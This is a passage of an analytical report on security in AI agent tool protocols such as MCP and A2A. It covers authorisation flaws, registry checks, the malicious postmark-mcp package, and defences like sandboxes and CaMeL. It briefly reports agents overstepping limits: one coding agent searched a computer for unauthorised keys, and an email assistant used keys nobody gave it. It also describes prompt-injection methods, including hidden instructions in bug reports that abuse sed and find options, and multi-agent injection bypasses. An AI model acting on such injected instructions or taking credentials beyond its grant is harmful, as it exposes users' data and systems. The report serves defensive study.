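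ARMO's comparison supports Anthropic's position that the launch itself is not a flaw. This part of MCP is meant to start programs that the user has chosen, and an SDK cannot determine from a command whether the program's author means harm. Even with a manifest, somebody would still have to examine the server behind it, and the malicious Postmark server would probably have passed for its first 15 versions.

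The evidence is less favourable to Anthropic on defaults. More than 30 accepted reports about one pattern suggest that developers routinely misunderstand what the SDK leaves to them. Even careful developers can fail, and flyingpenguin notes that Flowise, one of the affected projects, had added a filter that didn't work. The blog concedes that the exposure of 915 copies of LangFlow, a local tool, on the public internet looks more like a mistake by the people who installed it.

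Calabresi and Hirschoff's point about spreading the cost of a precaution applies here, since one change to an SDK can protect every product that uses it. The maintainers could have made the launch method safer without breaking every server. The SDK could refuse to start a program until the developer confirms that the configuration comes from a trusted source. Manifests could also run alongside the old method for a year or more, with warnings. The maintainers have accepted disruption on this scale for other reasons. In July 2026 they removed the protocol's handshake and sessions because developers wanted more reliable servers that were easier to scale, even though the change forced many developers to rewrite code. Demand for a safer launch method has been much weaker, perhaps because the people at risk rarely write the servers.

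### Authorisation and the cost of keeping an old method

Anyone on the internet can try to connect to a remote server, but the first version of MCP did not require these servers to check who was connecting. In March 2025 the maintainers added OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act for them at another service without sharing their password with that program.

Bucknall and colleagues call OAuth an optional feature of that version, while Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, call it the mandatory framework. Both can be true if a server could omit authorisation but had to use OAuth for any authorisation it offered over the web.

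Many MCP servers don't require authentication. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidate addresses, then sent each one an opening message and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication, 2,312 relied on fixed keys, and 2,428 used OAuth. Most of the open servers the team sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a system that a company had meant to keep internal.

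OAuth normally requires a developer to register a program with a service before the program can ask users for access. That is impractical when any host may connect to any server. The MCP specification therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), which lets a client register itself when it first connects. The client supplies the address where the server should send a user's authorisation code, which the client then exchanges for a token. If a server accepts any address from anyone, an attacker can register their own address and lure the bookkeeper to a genuine login page. When she approves the request, the server sends her code to the attacker.

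Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Registration flaws affected 115 of the servers (96.6%). The team tested only servers that supported DCR, so this is not an estimate for MCP servers in general. It also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be more secure than the ones it tested. Still, if developers got registration wrong on so many servers, it is probably too difficult to implement. Bucknall and colleagues likewise note that critics of DCR thought it was too demanding for server developers, who often lacked the expertise to implement it correctly.

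In November 2025 the maintainers made Client ID Metadata Documents the preferred method. Each client identifies itself by a web address where its developer publishes a description of it, including the addresses that may receive its codes. An attacker cannot easily publish such a document on another company's website.

The maintainers kept DCR as a fallback so that older software would still work. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the May 2026 study, 1,118 still advertised it. The July 2026 revision deprecated DCR, which means that developers should stop adopting it, but it still works, and the release announcement gives no date for its removal. Until it is removed, the developers and operators of servers that offer DCR have to secure a method that the maintainers have deprecated.

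Old methods can stay in use long after a more secure replacement is available. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, became a standard in 2000, but half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default in 2017. Bucknall and colleagues credit the eventual change to free certificates, browser warnings and a US government requirement for federal websites. They suggest that MCP's SDKs could similarly warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server. They claim that the conditions for a security deficit exist in MCP, but not that they have measured one.

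### What the July 2026 revision moved to developers and operators

The specification of 28 July 2026 narrowed what the protocol provides by removing sessions, which had let a server link one call from a client to the next. Now a server that needs to remember something between calls creates a handle, an identifier that the model passes back in the next call.

The maintainers prefer this because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. But an injected instruction could make the model reveal whatever it can see, so the server's developer has to make sure that a handle works only for the user who received it.

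The maintainers also deprecated the Roots, Sampling and Logging features, which will keep working for at least twelve months. *MCP 2026-07-28*, by noze, lists the project's suggested replacements.

| Function | Change in July 2026 | Who has the work now |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions, which linked a client's calls | Removed | Server developers, who create and protect handles |
| Roots, with which a client told a server which folders to use | Deprecated | Server developers and operators, who set the folders through tool parameters or configuration |
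| Sampling, with which a server used the client's model | Deprecated | Server developers, who connect to a model provider directly |
| Logging, with which a server sent log messages to the client | Deprecated | Server developers and operators, who write and collect logs by other means |
| Dynamic Client Registration | Deprecated | Server developers and operators, who must secure it for as long as they keep it |
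| Check on who issued an authorisation code | Now required | Client developers |

Sampling matters mainly because it lets the host inspect servers' requests to a model. For example, a server that wants a model to summarise a document sends its request through the host. If the server contacts a model provider directly instead, the host doesn't see the document being sent, and the server's developer needs its own account, keys and safeguards. However, ending Sampling will also stop malicious servers from using it to send their own prompts to the user's model.

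The revision strengthened the protocol in places where one program can check another. A client must now verify which authorisation server issued a code before using it, which prevents the client from confusing one server with another. Authorisation servers, in turn, "should" name themselves in their replies, but they are not required to. Clients also may no longer reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another.

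Operators can now have a gateway block particular tools without reading the whole message, because each request to a remote server includes the tool's name in a header. The block is reliable only if something also checks that this name matches the one in the message. Enterprise Managed Authorization, also new, is an optional extension, so it works only where both the client and the server support it.

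Moving work out of a protocol can make it safer, because developers have fewer parts to get wrong and companies already know how to run gateways and collect logs for ordinary web services. But practice will vary. Two servers may protect their handles differently, and a client cannot tell which one does it well.

### Why authority can grow along a delegation chain

When the email assistant asks the accounting company's agent to match invoices with orders, that agent needs only eleven invoices and a list of orders. If the assistant passes on a key to the whole mailbox, the accounting agent gets far more authority than it needs, and so does any agent it forwards the key to.

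The accounting agent also has its own powers, such as paying bills for its clients. An instruction hidden in an invoice could lead it to use them for someone who has no right to them, making it what security engineers call a confused deputy. The chain can therefore do things that the bookkeeper never authorised and that her assistant could not have done alone.

Zheng and Zhang propose a minimum rule, which they call delegation monotonicity. If C(A) is the set of agent A's original permissions, and D(A, B) is the set that A passes to agent B, then

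D(A, B) ⊆ C(A).

Under this rule, an agent cannot pass on authority it never had. Zheng and Zhang found no agent protocol that enforces it. Even if one did, an assistant could pass on its entire mailbox access without breaking the rule. A stricter version would limit D(A, B) to what the task needs, but a protocol cannot work that out from a request in ordinary language, so the user or the host has to decide.

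MCP sets limits at individual links. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) forbids servers to accept a token meant for someone else and pass it on to another service. But of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connect to another service on the user's behalf, so the user's authority crosses a second link, often to a different organisation. Some of these servers required proof at the first link that the program redeeming an authorization code was the one that had requested it, but the second link had no such protection.

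To find gaps like these systematically, Zheng and Zhang turned each protocol's documented rules and recommendations (37 for MCP) into a mathematical model. A program then searched every reachable state of the model for violations of 11 security principles. It found 33 violations across the 55 combinations of five protocols and 11 principles. Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on reference SDKs and official servers. They say the tests confirmed violations in working code, but they are withholding the detailed results while they report the flaws to the maintainers.

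Combinations of protocols did even worse, failing 20 of 21 checks. In one model, an attacker's instruction arrives in the output of an MCP tool and crosses a bridge, a program that connects MCP to A2A. An agent on the A2A side then gains more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol has security rules for the bridge or requires a record of what it does. Chains of MCP servers failed all five of their checks, including one on whether a server passes credentials on to the next.

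These results show that the protocols' rules allow such failures, but they do not measure how often the failures occur. The models contain only two or three agents with two capabilities, and they assume an attacker who can inject instructions and forge tool descriptions. The count of 33 includes both breaches of a protocol's own rules and failures to meet principles that Zheng and Zhang chose. The preprint dates from March 2026, so its criticism that MCP does not cancel credentials when a session closes applies to a feature that the July revision removed.

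Only a protocol designer can close some of the gaps. The building firm might want to tell the accounting agent to read eleven messages within the next hour and pass nothing on. The agent can obey only if both companies' software expresses such limits in the same way, and neither company can create that common format alone. A designer that provides one can reasonably let hosts and deployers choose the limits.

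A2A leaves more of this open than MCP does. It clearly defines how a task moves from submission to completion, and Zheng and Zhang found its message format complete where MCP's had a gap. But they found no rules in A2A on how far an agent may pass on authority, when it needs the user's consent or what it must log, and agents don't have to sign their cards. MCP at least has recommendations on consent and logging, so critics can check an implementation against them. If the accounting company's agent hands the building firm's orders to a third company, it breaks no rule of A2A. The building firm would have to forbid this in its contract with the accounting company and would need a way to detect it.

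## What should a registry check before and after it lists a tool?

The building firm's IT contractor found the invoice tool in a registry, so the registry was one of the few parties that could have stopped a bad tool before it reached the mailbox. The checks a registry can run depend on what it stores. A package registry such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, stores the code that people install. The official MCP Registry, which the protocol's maintainers launched in September 2025, stores only metadata, which covers each server's name and description, where to find it and how to start it. Other organisations can copy these entries into their own subregistries and add reviews, ratings or security checks.

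### What a verified name proves

Every name in the MCP Registry begins with its publisher's GitHub account or web domain. Someone who logs in as the GitHub user alice can publish only under names that start with `io.github.alice`. To use a company's domain, a publisher puts a public key in the domain's records or in a file on its website, then logs in with the matching private key. Model Context Protocol now allows only the owners of a GitHub organisation to publish under the organisation's name. Previously, ordinary members could do so too, and could even overwrite the organisation's servers.

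The registry also checks that a listing and its package belong together. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, an npm package must contain the name of its registry listing, and a Python package must include that name in its public description. Without this check, anyone could list somebody else's package as their own.

The check had a gap for container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The registry skipped the check whenever the service storing the image was refusing requests because it had received too many, according to *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) in the vulnerability database OSV. A publisher could then claim an image that belonged to someone else. The database rates the flaw as low severity, and a false claim doesn't let the claimant alter the image. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.7.9.

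These checks prove that the holder of an account or domain published the listing, and that whoever controls the package agreed to it. They don't prove that the publisher is honest, competent, or connected to the company users have in mind. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* points out that typosquatting, the use of a name that closely resembles a well-known one, is still possible. An account called "postmark-tools" could pass every check without any connection to Postmark.

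A dishonest author can sign a package as easily as an honest one, so digital signatures on packages have the same limit as A2A's signed agent cards.

### The postmark-mcp case

The email service Postmark had an official MCP server on GitHub but, as it later explained, had never published it on npm. The name `postmark-mcp` was therefore free on npm, and an unaffiliated developer copied the official code and published it under that name.

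The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every message to an address belonging to the developer. The agent received the same report of success as before. The emails' recipients would not have noticed either, because blind copies are hidden from other recipients.

The security company Koi found the line after its scanner flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September 2025. Koi reported the package to npm and asked the developer, who had planted the line, for an explanation. He gave none and deleted the package from npm himself.

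Deleting the package prevented new installations, but every copy of version 1.0.16 already on a computer kept sending emails to the developer until someone removed it. Postmark told users to uninstall the package, search their email logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by email. The logs could show the extra recipient, so a business that checked its outgoing mail might have caught the theft without knowing anything about the code.

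People probably trusted the package's name and copied code more than its record. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the 15 clean versions covered about two days. That would make two accounts of how the developer won people's trust less convincing. Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, and Postmark refers to trust built over 15 versions.

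Koi's estimate of the damage is also weak. Koi took 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use and counted each of those as one organisation. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, those 300 organisations would have between 3,000 and 15,000 emails stolen a day. But one developer can download a package many times, and automated systems download packages too. The Hacker News puts total downloads at 1,643, including the clean versions. Koi sells a product that blocks packages like this one, so it has an interest in a large figure.

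The developer would have passed an identity check. Koi describes him as a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had other legitimate projects. If he had listed the server in the MCP Registry, the GitHub login would have confirmed his account, and the package check would have confirmed that the package was his.

The name was misleading from the first version, when a scan of the code would have found nothing wrong. The MCP Registry's terms forbid listings that falsely imply a connection with another company, so Postmark could have complained before any email was stolen. A registry that compared new names with those of well-known companies could have asked the developer on the first day for proof of a connection with Postmark.

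### Who is supposed to look at the code

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* leaves security scanning to package registries, which store the code, and to subregistries, which can add their own checks. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, as of July 2026, the registry's maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They don't promise to find these things, and they advise users of the registry's data to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

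Under its terms of use, Model Context Protocol (2025) provides the registry "as is", accepts no responsibility for the servers in it and recommends that users evaluate each one before using it. Publishers must agree not to share malware. These terms place duties on publishers, who may be dishonest, and on users, who usually can't read code.

One of the maintainers explained the reasoning in 2025 in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a discussion on the project's GitHub pages. The registry doesn't host code, so removing malicious code falls to the services that do. The maintainer called this view "perhaps naive" and accepted that the project probably needed some central way to deal with bad entries, but it had no long-term staff to run one.

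The argument is reasonable for ordinary malware in a package. npm has the files and can delete them, and repeating its scan would add little. The argument works less well for remote servers, because no package registry holds their code, and for poisoned tool descriptions, which a scanner that looks for harmful code may miss.

| Party | What it can do about a malicious server | Whom it may expect to act |
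|---|---|---|
| Package registry | Scan the code; delete the package | People who report abuse |
| MCP Registry | Check the name; mark the entry as deleted | Package registries and subregistries |
| Subregistry | Scan the server, attach a warning or leave it out | Package registries for scanning; the MCP Registry for news of deletions |
| Host application | Choose a subregistry; check some files before installation | The subregistry |
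| Deployer | Approve or block the server; search its own logs | Everyone above |

A malicious server can get past all five parties if each expects another to catch it. Subregistries matter most in the design because the maintainers intend host applications to use them instead of reading the official registry directly, but subregistries have no obligation to scan anything. A subregistry that copies every entry and adds only a nicer website protects users no better than the official registry does, though it may look curated.

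In the same discussion, a member of the team behind NuGet, Microsoft's package registry, said the arrangement made the MCP Registry and its subregistries collectively responsible for keeping the ecosystem clean, whereas other public registries carry that responsibility alone. When responsibility is shared this way, it is unclear who must answer for a bad server that gets through.

When the registry launched, Model Context Protocol announced that community members would flag bad servers and maintainers would then remove them. That approach has changed little, and the registry is still in preview. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, from April 2026, includes moderation tools in the working group's scope, but none of its seven work items is a scanner for malicious servers. The group had four members and one half-hour working session a week. The charter's success criteria include 99.9%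 uptime but no target for finding or removing malicious entries.

A group of that size can't inspect thousands of servers. But the registry's backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft, which sell products that become more useful as the number of servers grows. If those who profit from a risky activity should pay for its harms, the lack of staff is a weak excuse for these companies, though a good one for the volunteers.

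### Why vulnerable servers stay in the catalogue

Under the moderation policy, the maintainers remove malware but not servers whose authors introduced security vulnerabilities by mistake. If the invoice tool has a flaw that lets a stranger read the mailbox, its listing can stay even after someone has published the details.

There are good reasons for a registry not to remove every server that has a flaw. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in every remote server they tested, so a strict rule could remove much of the catalogue. The seriousness of a flaw also depends on how people use the server, and one that matters a great deal on the public internet may be harmless on a single laptop. Removing an entry doesn't repair the copies that people have already installed.

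Instead of removing a server or staying silent, a registry can leave it listed and attach a warning. The format for subregistries already allows this. The sample entry in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* includes the date of the last security scan and the number of vulnerabilities it found. A host application could show these details to the IT contractor before installation. However, no one is required to run the scan and fill in the result.

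### What scanning can catch

ClawHub is the official marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent platform. It lists skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that teach an agent to do a task. *341 Malicious Skills, Zero Registry Checks* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that an attacker uploaded 341 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January 2026. The skills had professional documentation and believable names such as "csv-data-parser".

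The security vendor PolicyLayer describes a coordinated attack that mainly delivered Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. The company says later scans found more than 800 malicious skills, about 20% of the marketplace. The increase could reflect new uploads, better scanning or both. Malicious skills may have made up a much smaller share of actual installations.

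These skills were already malicious when the attacker uploaded them, so a check before listing could have caught them. Hundreds of uploads in three days are also suspicious in themselves, and a limit on new listings per account would have slowed the attacker even if nobody had looked at the code. The MCP Registry's maintainers are considering stricter limits like this. A check before listing would have approved postmark-mcp, because it was harmless at that point. Only a second check, on version 1.0.16, could have found the extra line.

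The simplest scanners compare a package with a list of known malware. This takes little computation and rarely flags a legitimate package, but it misses new malware. The public record for postmark-mcp, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version. A scanner that relied only on OSV's list would have passed the package for those nine days.

Another method is to look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program contacting an unfamiliar address. Koi's scanner caught postmark-mcp this way, but Koi doesn't say how often the scanner flags harmless packages. Many businesses blind-copy their outgoing mail to an archive, and the code for doing so would look much like the code postmark-mcp used to steal mail. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know who owns the address receiving the copies and whether the user agreed to send them.

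False alarms become a serious problem when malicious tools are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and a marketplace lists 4,000 skills, of which 800 are malicious. The scanner flags 720 malicious skills and 160 harmless ones. When malicious skills are this common, more than four in five alarms are correct, so the marketplace could reasonably block every flagged skill until someone has reviewed it.

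Now suppose the same scanner checks a catalogue of 20,000 servers, of which 20 are malicious. It catches 18 of them but also flags 999 harmless servers, so fewer than one alarm in 50 is correct. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing every alarm takes about 250 hours. Many developers also release new versions often, and each release can set off another alarm. If the registry blocked every flagged server automatically, it would shut out the 999 harmless servers along with the 18 malicious ones.

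Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the number of harmless servers flagged to about 100, which would help reviewers far more than catching the last two malicious servers. One way to reduce false alarms is to examine only what has changed. A reviewer who compared version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp with the previous version would have had to read only one new line. Comparing it with Postmark's official code would have shown the same line.

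Independent tests would help registries choose a scanner, but the MCP Registry's terms forbid publishers to share malware "even in good faith or for research purposes". A researcher therefore can't upload a sample to the live registry to see whether anyone in the chain catches it. The ban is reasonable because somebody might install the sample, but the maintainers could arrange such tests with researchers on a separate copy of the registry.

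### Pinning a version and withdrawing a server

Users can protect themselves against a malicious update by pinning, which means telling the installer to use one exact version. A business that had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would not have received the line of code that copied its emails. But developers often leave out the version. SafeDep reproduces a sample configuration from GitHub's documentation that starts a server by name alone, so the installer chooses the version.

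Pinning works best with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, its hash changes. For one type of package, called MCPB, the publisher must include a hash in the listing. The MCP Registry doesn't check this hash, but clients do before they install the package. This is sensible because the client has the file that is about to run, whereas the publisher could replace the file after the registry checked it.

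Container images are less consistent. A publisher may identify an image by its digest, which is a hash, or by a tag, which is a label such as "1.0.0". A tag's owner can usually move it to a different image. The registry doesn't allow changes to a published version's metadata, apart from its status, but a listing that uses a tag can still lead to new code. Requiring digests would prevent this and add little work for publishers, whose tools can calculate them automatically.

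Pinning a tool to one version blocks fixes as well as malicious changes, so a business that pins needs someone to decide when to update. The building firm has nobody who can do this, so it would probably either accept every update or never update. A subregistry could review new versions before passing them on, which would do the work once for all its users.

When a server turns out to be malicious, several organisations need to know. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* asks people to report the server to the package registry first, then open an issue on the MCP Registry's GitHub page. If the maintainers agree, they change the entry's status to "deleted". Subregistries see the change when they next collect the data, which the maintainers expect them to do about once an hour. Subregistries "may prefer" to drop the server, but they don't have to.

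The member of the NuGet team worried about this delay. A slow subregistry can keep offering a malicious server long after the official registry has marked it as deleted, and the official registry has no power over the subregistry. The team member suggested a public log of deletions so that subregistries wouldn't need to collect the whole list each time. Subregistries can now request only the entries that have changed since a given date, which achieves much of the same purpose.

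The "deleted" status also doesn't show whether a server contained malware, was spam or had stopped working. A firm that has installed a malicious server needs to uninstall it and change its passwords, but one that has installed a broken server can ignore the deletion. With a separate label for confirmed malware, subregistries could see which deletions are urgent.

A notice to subregistries wouldn't reach computers already running the server. The guidance for subregistries covers what they list, and the official registry has no record of who has installed which servers. The postmark-mcp victims had to learn about the theft from the news, a security company or Postmark. A host application could detect these servers by comparing those it has installed with the list of confirmed malware each time it starts.

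### Open listings, curated directories and private allowlists

Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a server in the official registry, and its charter rules out choosing between servers on behalf of users. This suits small developers, who can list a server for free and get the same kind of entry as a large company. But users have to judge the servers themselves, and that effort is worthwhile mainly for organisations with a lot to lose.

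A curated directory does some of this judging in advance. GitHub runs one, and its *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells developers to publish in the official registry first and then email GitHub to request inclusion. The software company Stacklok publishes the criteria for its directory, which include the number of GitHub stars and maintainers and the licence. Stacklok combines automated checks with manual reviews, repeats the automated checks regularly and separates "Verified" servers from experimental ones.

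Criteria like these favour projects that are already popular. A new server has few stars because few people have found it, and few will find it if the directory leaves it out. Popularity is also a poor substitute for reading the code. An attacker can copy a well-known project, as the postmark-mcp developer did, and a popular server can change hands. Stacklok's experimental category reduces the disadvantage for newcomers by giving them somewhere to start.

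A curated directory can be useful without covering every server. One that reviewed only servers from identifiable companies would cover more than half of the downloads in Stein's data. It would disadvantage the thousands of small developers whose servers it left out, especially if host applications started to treat absence from the directory as a warning.

The risk to competition is greater when the owner of a directory also makes tools. According to the launch announcement, each client was expected to have its own marketplace, and several of the companies that build clients also build servers. Such a company could delay a rival's listing and call it a security decision, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove. This would be harder to do if the company had to publish its criteria, give a reason for each refusal and allow appeals to someone outside the company. The official registry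 handles appeals publicly, through GitHub issues, but they matter less there because it refuses so few listings.

Private allowlists give a company the most control. Its security team approves certain servers, and staff can't use any others. JFrog's *Security and Validation*, the documentation for one commercial product, describes a second level at which the company also chooses which of a server's tools staff may use. The building firm could allow the tool that moves messages and block the one that sends them, so that an agent following a hidden instruction in an invoice couldn't use that server to email the firm's contacts.

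How well an allowlist protects a company depends on how carefully the company reviews the tools on it. A company that wanted its agent to send email through Postmark would have approved the sending tool in postmark-mcp, which is where the blind copying happened. To protect itself, the company would also have needed to approve one exact version and review the next before accepting it. Banks do this kind of review routinely, but it means that a small developer has to persuade each customer's security team separately, which is much easier for a large supplier with compliance staff.

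## What do host applications owe their users, and what can users be asked to judge?

An agent can do harm even with a tool that its owner has carefully reviewed, so someone has to control the agent's individual actions as well as which tools it can use. The host application can do this best because it handles the request, each call and each result, and no tool runs until it sends the call. The Frontier Model Forum calls the software that runs an agent's steps the "harness" and describes it as a natural control point because the agent's actions pass through it.

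The host can't monitor a call once it reaches a remote server, so before sending the call, the host has to decide what the tool can access, which key the tool uses and whether a person must approve the call.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

Some controls work regardless of what the model has read. The Frontier Model Forum calls these deterministic, as opposed to probabilistic controls such as classifiers, which estimate whether a text or action is dangerous. A cleverly worded invoice may get past a classifier, but the tool still cannot open a folder that the operating system blocks it from accessing.

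If the invoice tool runs on the bookkeeper's computer, the host can start it in a sandbox. MCP's official code doesn't provide one, so the host's developer has to add it. The tool needs only one folder and a connection to the firm's mail service. If the sandbox blocks everything else, a hijacked tool can't read the payroll files or upload them to a stranger's server.

The tool could still misuse the mail service, which it needs for its work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on defending business agents, points out that a sandbox that permits email can't stop an agent from sending confidential data in a plausible message. A narrow credential that lets the assistant read and move messages but not send them would prevent this.

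Permissions can also be temporary. The Frontier Model Forum discusses granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it straight afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring jobs such as a daily calendar update. Temporary permission would suit the bookkeeper, who files invoices only once a month.

The host should also stop the agent from using keys that nobody gave it for the task. The email assistant used such keys when it logged in to a supplier's system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agent. The agent failed to log in to a service and searched the computer's settings for other keys instead of asking.

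Logs help the building firm repair the damage after an attack, though they don't prevent one. A useful log records the user's request, each call with its details, the result, and who or what approved it. The firm could use those entries to find out which messages a hijacked assistant had moved and whether the bookkeeper had asked it to.

### Penetration tests of two agent products

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran on proprietary agent products in 2025.

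The first product helped developers fix bugs on GitHub. When a developer added a special tag to a bug report, the assistant read the report, examined a copy of the code and proposed a fix. It could run commands on its own server, but only from an approved list that left out dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. The testers found that two approved commands, `sed` and `find`, have little-known options for running other commands. Anyone who could open a bug report could hide instructions in it telling the assistant to use those options. Once a developer tagged the report, the server would run the attacker's code.

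The server also had poor isolation. The testers connected it to an outside machine and reached stored copies of other repositories that used the assistant. The company's monitoring did not flag this kind of activity because it came from a trusted internal service. The development team had assumed the infrastructure was secure enough because it had already hosted ordinary applications.

The second product let customers build their own agents. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before using an agent in production. The testers could run any Python code and connect to any outside address. They also found security certificates on the system and data that remained between sessions.

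Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and the testers attacked a pre-production copy of the first. The tests show that a successful prompt injection does not have to become a serious breach. Blocking outbound connections would have kept the testers from connecting to the outside machine, even after the assistant had followed the hidden instructions. Eykholt and colleagues recommend that developers treat all code an agent runs as untrusted, isolate it, restrict its network access, control each tool separately and log the agent's own steps. The tested products did not always take these precautions.

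### Keeping private data, untrusted content and outside communication apart

The email assistant has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal that no agent should have all three at once, at least until developers have better defences against prompt injection.

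Outside communication is the easiest of the three to remove from an assistant that files invoices, because it can move messages without sending any. If the assistant also has to answer suppliers, the firm could let it write only to approved addresses. The host's developer also has to block less obvious ways of sending data out. An agent that opens web links can leak data by including it in the URL, and some developers now stop agents from automatically opening URLs that aren't already publicly indexed.

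Untrusted content is harder to remove, because invoices come from outside. The assistant could read only mail from known suppliers, but it would miss a new supplier's first invoice, and a thief might have taken over a known supplier's account. The firm could instead limit the private data the assistant can read by giving it a separate address that receives only invoices. A hidden instruction could then expose what other suppliers charge, but not letters from the firm's bank.

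The rule mainly prevents theft, so an assistant that cannot send anything could still follow a hidden instruction to move the bank's fraud warnings into a folder that nobody opens. The rule also has to cover the whole session, because a user who connects a second server may restore the missing ability. It makes the assistant less useful too, since many people want one that reads and answers their mail.

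### CaMeL and the cost of strict separation

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which is meant to let one agent keep all three abilities safely. It builds on Willison's idea of having one model plan the work and another read the untrusted text.

The planning model sees the bookkeeper's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

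1. find this month's messages with attachments;
2. ask the second model whether each attachment is an invoice;
3. if it is, move the message to the invoice folder.

CaMeL's second, quarantined model reads the attachments but cannot call tools. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and makes the calls. If an invoice contains an instruction to forward the bank's messages, only the quarantined model reads it. At worst, that model gives a wrong answer and the assistant misfiles a message, because the program has no step that forwards anything. But the planner trusts the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description could still change the plan.

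Even when the models are separated, an attacker may be able to redirect data that the plan sends. The bookkeeper might ask the assistant to send a payment summary to the address on each invoice, and a thief could put their own address on one. CaMeL therefore labels data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels against the host's policies before each call. A policy could block the email because the thief isn't permitted to read the summary.

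Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that only two attacks succeeded. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark's text matching counted as a successful attack.

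Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but show that it fails at many ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 attempts at the ordinary tasks (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off, when some attacks got through. Garby and colleagues are promoting a rival system, but they cite a similar result from another team, in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 tasks in a workplace chat program.

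The policies block so much because useful work often depends on untrusted data. To pay an invoice, an agent has to use the account number printed on it, and an interpreter can't check whether that account belongs to the supplier or a thief. The other team suggested asking the user to confirm such steps, so even a very strict design can rely on the user's approval.

Labels can also miss a leak. Garby and colleagues wrote a program in which CaMeL sends an email only if a secret bank balance is above a certain amount. The email contains no private data, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above that amount.

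CaMeL's protection also weakens when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applications. The first two agents treated the text from the database as untrusted, but the coordinating agent included it in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

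Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with their design, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. If the building firm's assistant used this design to contact the accounting company's agent, both companies would need software that keeps the two channels separate.

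Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planner must plan for screens it will never see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), protected agents kept at most 57% of leading models' performance on a test of ordinary computer tasks. An attacker could still mislead these agents with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, because the plan already included a step for closing such notices.

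For now, CaMeL suits routine jobs such as filing invoices, where the host can plan the steps in advance. For open-ended work, most hosts still rely on approval prompts, classifiers or both.

### How often people approve, and what they notice

The best data on approval comes from Anthropic, which first reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, perhaps because they read plans more closely, or only because they more often want a different plan.

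An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, which can review actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

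The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so asking a person to approve everything the classifier had passed would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

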